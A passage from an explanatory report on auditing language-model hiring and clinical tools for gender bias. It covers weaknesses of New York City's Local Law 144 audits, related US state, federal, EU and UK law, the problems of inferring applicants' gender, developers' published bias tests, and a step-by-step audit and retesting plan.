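The audit can also understate a gap when the tool produces scores. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. In the earlier example, men's scores average 75 and women's average 73. With equal numbers of each, about 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer sets the cutoff so high that only 5% of men pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.65. The published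 audit would still report 0.85, which looks acceptable under the four-fifths rule.

Pooling jobs can hide a gap completely, as in this invented example:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 200 of 500 | 140 of 500 | 0.70 |
| Care assistant | 140 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.70 |
| Both together | 340 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

The city's FAQ allows this. Auditors may combine data from several employers, even if those employers hired for different types of position. A hospital could make the same mistake by pooling data across specialties, since the models that Tsintsiper and colleagues tested guessed "female" for psychiatry and "male" for cardiology.

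Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling results across jobs had hidden racial gaps in a hiring tool that wasn't a language model. They studied 4 million applications screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

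An impact ratio can also suggest bias where there is none, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications. According to one comment in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, an audit based only on impact ratios would probably be misleading because it ignores whether the scores are valid.

Another weakness is that an audit remains valid for a year, and the FAQ doesn't mention a model update as a reason to repeat it. An employer whose vendor replaces the model a day after the audit could argue that the old result still counts.

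The New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective" between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found few problems, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations. Some of these concerned the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the auditors. They add that most of the test complaints the staff made by phone never reached the agency.

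The agency agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that no one has complained about, even though applicants can rarely tell that an audit is missing or poor. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not require a stricter audit.

### State rules on notice, review and discrimination

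An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force from 1 January 2026, requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and bans discriminatory uses of it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions, and specifically forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. It doesn't mention other proxies, but a tool that penalised career breaks, for example, could still have a discriminatory effect.

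California has two sets of rules. Its employment regulations apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools, require employers to keep records for four years, and make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence. Its privacy regulations, which start in January, are narrower. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they cover only businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement.

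Such a business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. A hiring tool can be exempt if it assesses only the ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The rule doesn't require a bias test, but an employer that wants to rely on the exemption has good reason to run one.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. If a system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role and tell the person how to request more information,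 such as the system's version number. The person can also ask how to correct inaccurate data and can request human review, which the deployer must offer as far as is commercially reasonable.

These rights are poorly suited to correcting gender attribution. People can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. If a summary in the file calls a man "she", the pronoun is a factual error that he can ask the deployer to correct. If the model only treats him as a woman when it scores his application, the file contains nothing to correct, and the deployer could call the guess a prediction. The law also exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review, which may include the scribe or translation model that introduced the wrong pronoun.

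The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the law's start date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies have no binding grace period, only a statement that the attorney general will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue under it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

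### US federal law

American law also prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. Several federal agencies announced in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing civil rights laws apply to automated systems. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue employers over disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, but they can expect less help from the government.

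A paired test is more relevant to disparate treatment, which the order does not change. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court reasoned that an employer breaks the law if it intentionally relies on an employee's sex and would have decided differently had the employee been of a different sex. A paired test makes this comparison for a model's decisions. It is less clear whether a model's response to a name would count as the employer's intent, and a single changed decision may be noise. Still, an employer that ignored a large, consistent gap in its own paired test would be in a weak legal position.

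The US Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory step in the selection process. A good overall impact ratio therefore may not protect an employer if one screening step puts women at a disadvantage.

Employers still face legal risk when they buy the tool from a vendor. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law because it screens applicants for its clients. But Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, told Dunham that the legal exposure lies with the company doing the hiring.

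The US health department adopted a separate regulation for health care in 2024, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use sex, race or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, which weakened its protection for transgender patients.

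This duty works best for a traditional risk calculator with a field for sex. A language model that reads free text has no such field, but it may infer a patient's sex from their job or smoking habit, as Ngo and colleagues found. A hospital that checked only lists of input variables would miss this inference. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies, so a hospital should treat any model that reads patient notes as one that uses sex.

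### The EU and the UK

The EU AI Act classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage and assistance to judges as high-risk. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay among eight changes that developers and deployers should prioritise.

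Once the duties apply, developers will have to examine their data for bias, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Deployers will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Of the laws covered here, this requirement comes closest to requiring invariance, but the Act sets no limit on how many decisions may flip. Technical standards could set one. Until they do, a deployer can ask for flip rates and noise floors in its contract with the developer.

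European data protection law already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, and it generally gives the person the right to challenge the decision and have a human intervene. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an employer can't necessarily avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve whatever a model recommends. The UK relaxed its restrictions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the rights to an explanation, to human intervention and to challenge the decision.

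The law also requires personal data to be accurate, which gives people a direct way to correct a wrong pronoun or gender marker. In March 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had to correct a refugee's recorded gender if it was inaccurate, and couldn't demand proof of surgery first. This helps when the error is in a record but, as in Colorado, a guess that affects only a score is much harder to correct.

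### Finding out people's gender

An auditor comparing decisions about women and men has to know each person's gender, but many people haven't stated it. In the pymetrics data, 52% of applicants had no recorded gender. Software can guess the missing genders from first names, but this repeats the error that the auditor is supposed to investigate.

According to New York City's FAQ, auditors can't use inferred or imputed data. If an employer has too little data, the auditor can use other employers' data or test data. The published summary has to give the number of people whose category is unknown.

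The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024. It found that some tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their applications, or from their names alone. The regulator concluded that the guesses weren't accurate enough to monitor bias, and that companies often made them without a lawful basis and without the candidates' knowledge.

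Even a fairly accurate guess can change the result of an audit. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, the tool selects 50% of the men and 39% of the women, and the guesses are wrong for 10% of each group. The people labelled as men are then 90% men and 10% women:

- selection rate of people labelled as men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 39% = 48.9%
- selection rate of people labelled as women: 0.9 × 39% + 0.1 × 50% = 40.1%

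The true impact ratio is 0.78, but the audit reports 0.82, so a result below the four-fifths threshold becomes one above it.

An audit can also overstate the gap between men and women. If the hiring model responds to names, it may select 50% of people with typically male names and 39% of people with typically female names, whatever their gender. An auditor who infers gender from the same names then reports a ratio of 0.78, although the true ratio for men and women is 0.82. An Italian man called Andrea could lose points because an American model treats him as a woman, and the auditor would count his rejection as a woman's. To correct the ratio, an auditor therefore needs to know how the hiring model uses names as well as the error rate.

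The best source is still a voluntary form that only the auditor sees, and the form should state what the data is for. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the French railway company SNCF did not need to know customers' titles ("Monsieur" or "Madame") to sell them tickets. Checking for discrimination is a much better reason to ask about gender, provided the deployer uses the answers only for that.

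European law places special restrictions on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. Gender isn't in this category, so recording that someone is a woman usually needs only an ordinary legal basis, but data that reveals someone's gender transition may count as health data. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that this now covers developers and deployers of all AI systems, but only where the use is strictly necessary.

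When applicants can choose whether to state their gender, some don't, and they may differ from those who do. A simple check is to compare the selection rates of the two groups. If the tool selects 40% of those who state their gender and 25% of those who don't, the audit doesn't represent all applicants.

Audits can also miss small groups. New York's rules let an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the pymetrics data, 0.07% of applicants had "Other" as their gender, so an auditor would almost certainly leave out a separate category for nonbinary people.

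A paired test avoids most of these problems because the tester chooses which gender each version shows and doesn't need to know anyone's real gender. The tester can also include as many nonbinary versions as they want. But a paired test misses proxies for gender, so the audit still needs to compare real outcomes among people who have stated their gender.

### What developers publish

A deployer might hope to rely on the developer's own bias tests, such as the one OpenAI published for ChatGPT in October 2024. The test kept users' requests the same and changed only the user's name. A language model then compared the replies and found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for some kinds of task in older models. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest rates.

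That test was well designed for its purpose, and using real requests made it more realistic than most. However, it counted only stereotypes, so it could miss other differences in treatment. If a model suggested a slightly lower salary to a woman than to a man, the test might not count it, because each reply would look reasonable on its own.

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, included results on BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes with two people. Some scenes don't contain enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". Others contain the answer, which may go against a stereotype. BBQ tests whether a model guesses from stereotypes and whether it follows the facts it has. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overall safety results with no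 breakdown by gender.

None of these tests measures stability across contexts. OpenAI's test changed the user's name but not the irrelevant text around the request, and BBQ scores answers to fixed scenes. A model could do well on both and still write "she" for a mechanic because of the pronoun used for a customer.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so a deployer should read the card for the exact version it uses. A useful card includes separate results for women and men, a noise floor, and a test that changes only irrelevant text. Even such a card wouldn't cover the deployer's own instructions, which Karvonen and Marks found can create a gap by themselves.

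### An audit plan

The plan below is for an employer that screens CVs with a language model, but a hospital or insurer could adapt it. The plan's limits are examples, since the law doesn't set them.

1. **Scope.** List every step at which a model reads or writes about a person, including summaries and translations. For each step, write down what a wrong gender could change. Test the steps separately and then test the whole chain. Record the model version, the settings and the full instructions.

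2. **Auditor.** Choose someone who didn't build, sell or choose the system and has no financial interest in the result. New York's FAQ gives similar criteria. An internal team can run the tests if an outsider checks the design and the raw results.

3. **Cases.** Draw past cases at random within each group of jobs, so that rare jobs don't disappear. Include the messy ones, such as CVs with unusual layouts, career breaks or text in two languages.

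4. **Versions.** Use the same versions, rewordings and identical reruns as in the paired test described earlier, and add a nonbinary version where the system should handle one.

5. **Limits.** Set these before anyone sees a result, along with what will happen if the system exceeds them. For example, the employer might require the whole 95% range for the gap between women's and men's selection rates to lie within 3 percentage points of zero. It might also require that changing the gender flips at most 5 points more decisions than rerunning the same text, and that harmless rewording flips at most 5% of decisions.

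6. **Outcomes.** Compare real decisions about women and men who have stated their gender, using the employer's actual cutoff and not the median. Take relevant qualifications into account, and look for a proxy behind any gap that the paired test doesn't explain.

An audit needs enough cases for the 95% range to fit within its limits. With 2,700 cases that vary as much as those in the earlier example, the range extends about 1.4 points on each side of the estimate, so a model with no real gap would almost always meet the 3-point limit. With 300 cases, the range would extend about 4.2 points on each side, and even a model with no real gap would fail.

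The rewording limit protects individual applicants. A system can treat women and men equally on average and still reject people because of a trivial change in wording. An employer that checks only the gender gap would approve such a system.

Wrong pronouns in records need a different test because any error counts. If a hospital compares the pronouns in 300 draft notes with those the patients use and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one error in 300 notes about 95% of the time. The sample should include extra patients whose pronouns don't match their name or old records, and the hospital should report their results separately, because a 1% error rate overall could mean a 50% rate for a group that makes up 2% of patients.

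The auditor should report results separately for each group of jobs or medical specialties, and combine gender with age and ethnicity where there are enough cases. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold and none is biased, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, the share of positions found to have an adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%.

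The correction also makes it easier to miss a real gap. A sensible compromise is to report the figures with and without it, and to repeat the test with new cases for any group that exceeds the limit only before correction. If a group has too few cases, the report should call the result inconclusive rather than a pass.

The full audit report should go to a manager with the authority to stop using the system, and to the people who review its decisions. The public summary should give the flip rate, the noise floor and the number of cases as well as the impact ratios. Individual gender data should stay with the auditor. Anyone who contests a decision should be able to see the results of rerunning their case and which version of the model was used.

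If the system fails, the right response depends on the kind of failure, as the comparison of safeguards shows. After any fix, the auditor should repeat the test on new cases, because a prompt adjusted until it passes on one set of CVs may fail on another.

**When to test again.** A yearly audit is too infrequent for systems whose models and instructions can change in an afternoon. These events should lead to a new test:

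| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or provider | The paired test, rewordings and noise floor, for every step that uses the model |
| Changed instructions, template or temperature | The same tests on a stored set of cases |
| New document type, such as cover letters or interview transcripts | A new sample of those documents, after checking which gender cues they contain |
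| New group of jobs, medical specialty or language | New cases, with separate results |
| Changed cutoff | Selection rates and flips, recalculated from stored scores |
| A complaint or a corrected pronoun | That person's case, many times in each version, and then similar cases |
| A year without any of these | The whole audit |

Deployers don't always know when a model has changed. Colorado's law will require developers to notify deployers of updates likely to affect a system's output in a relevant way, including changes to model parameters and default settings. But developers only have to give notice "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change.

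A deployer can protect itself against model changes by using a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and by regularly rerunning 100 stored cases. If the noise floor is 8%, about eight decisions should differ from the stored ones each time. Fifteen or more would differ by chance in only 1 or 2% of checks, so that result should prompt a full retest even if the provider hasn't announced an update.
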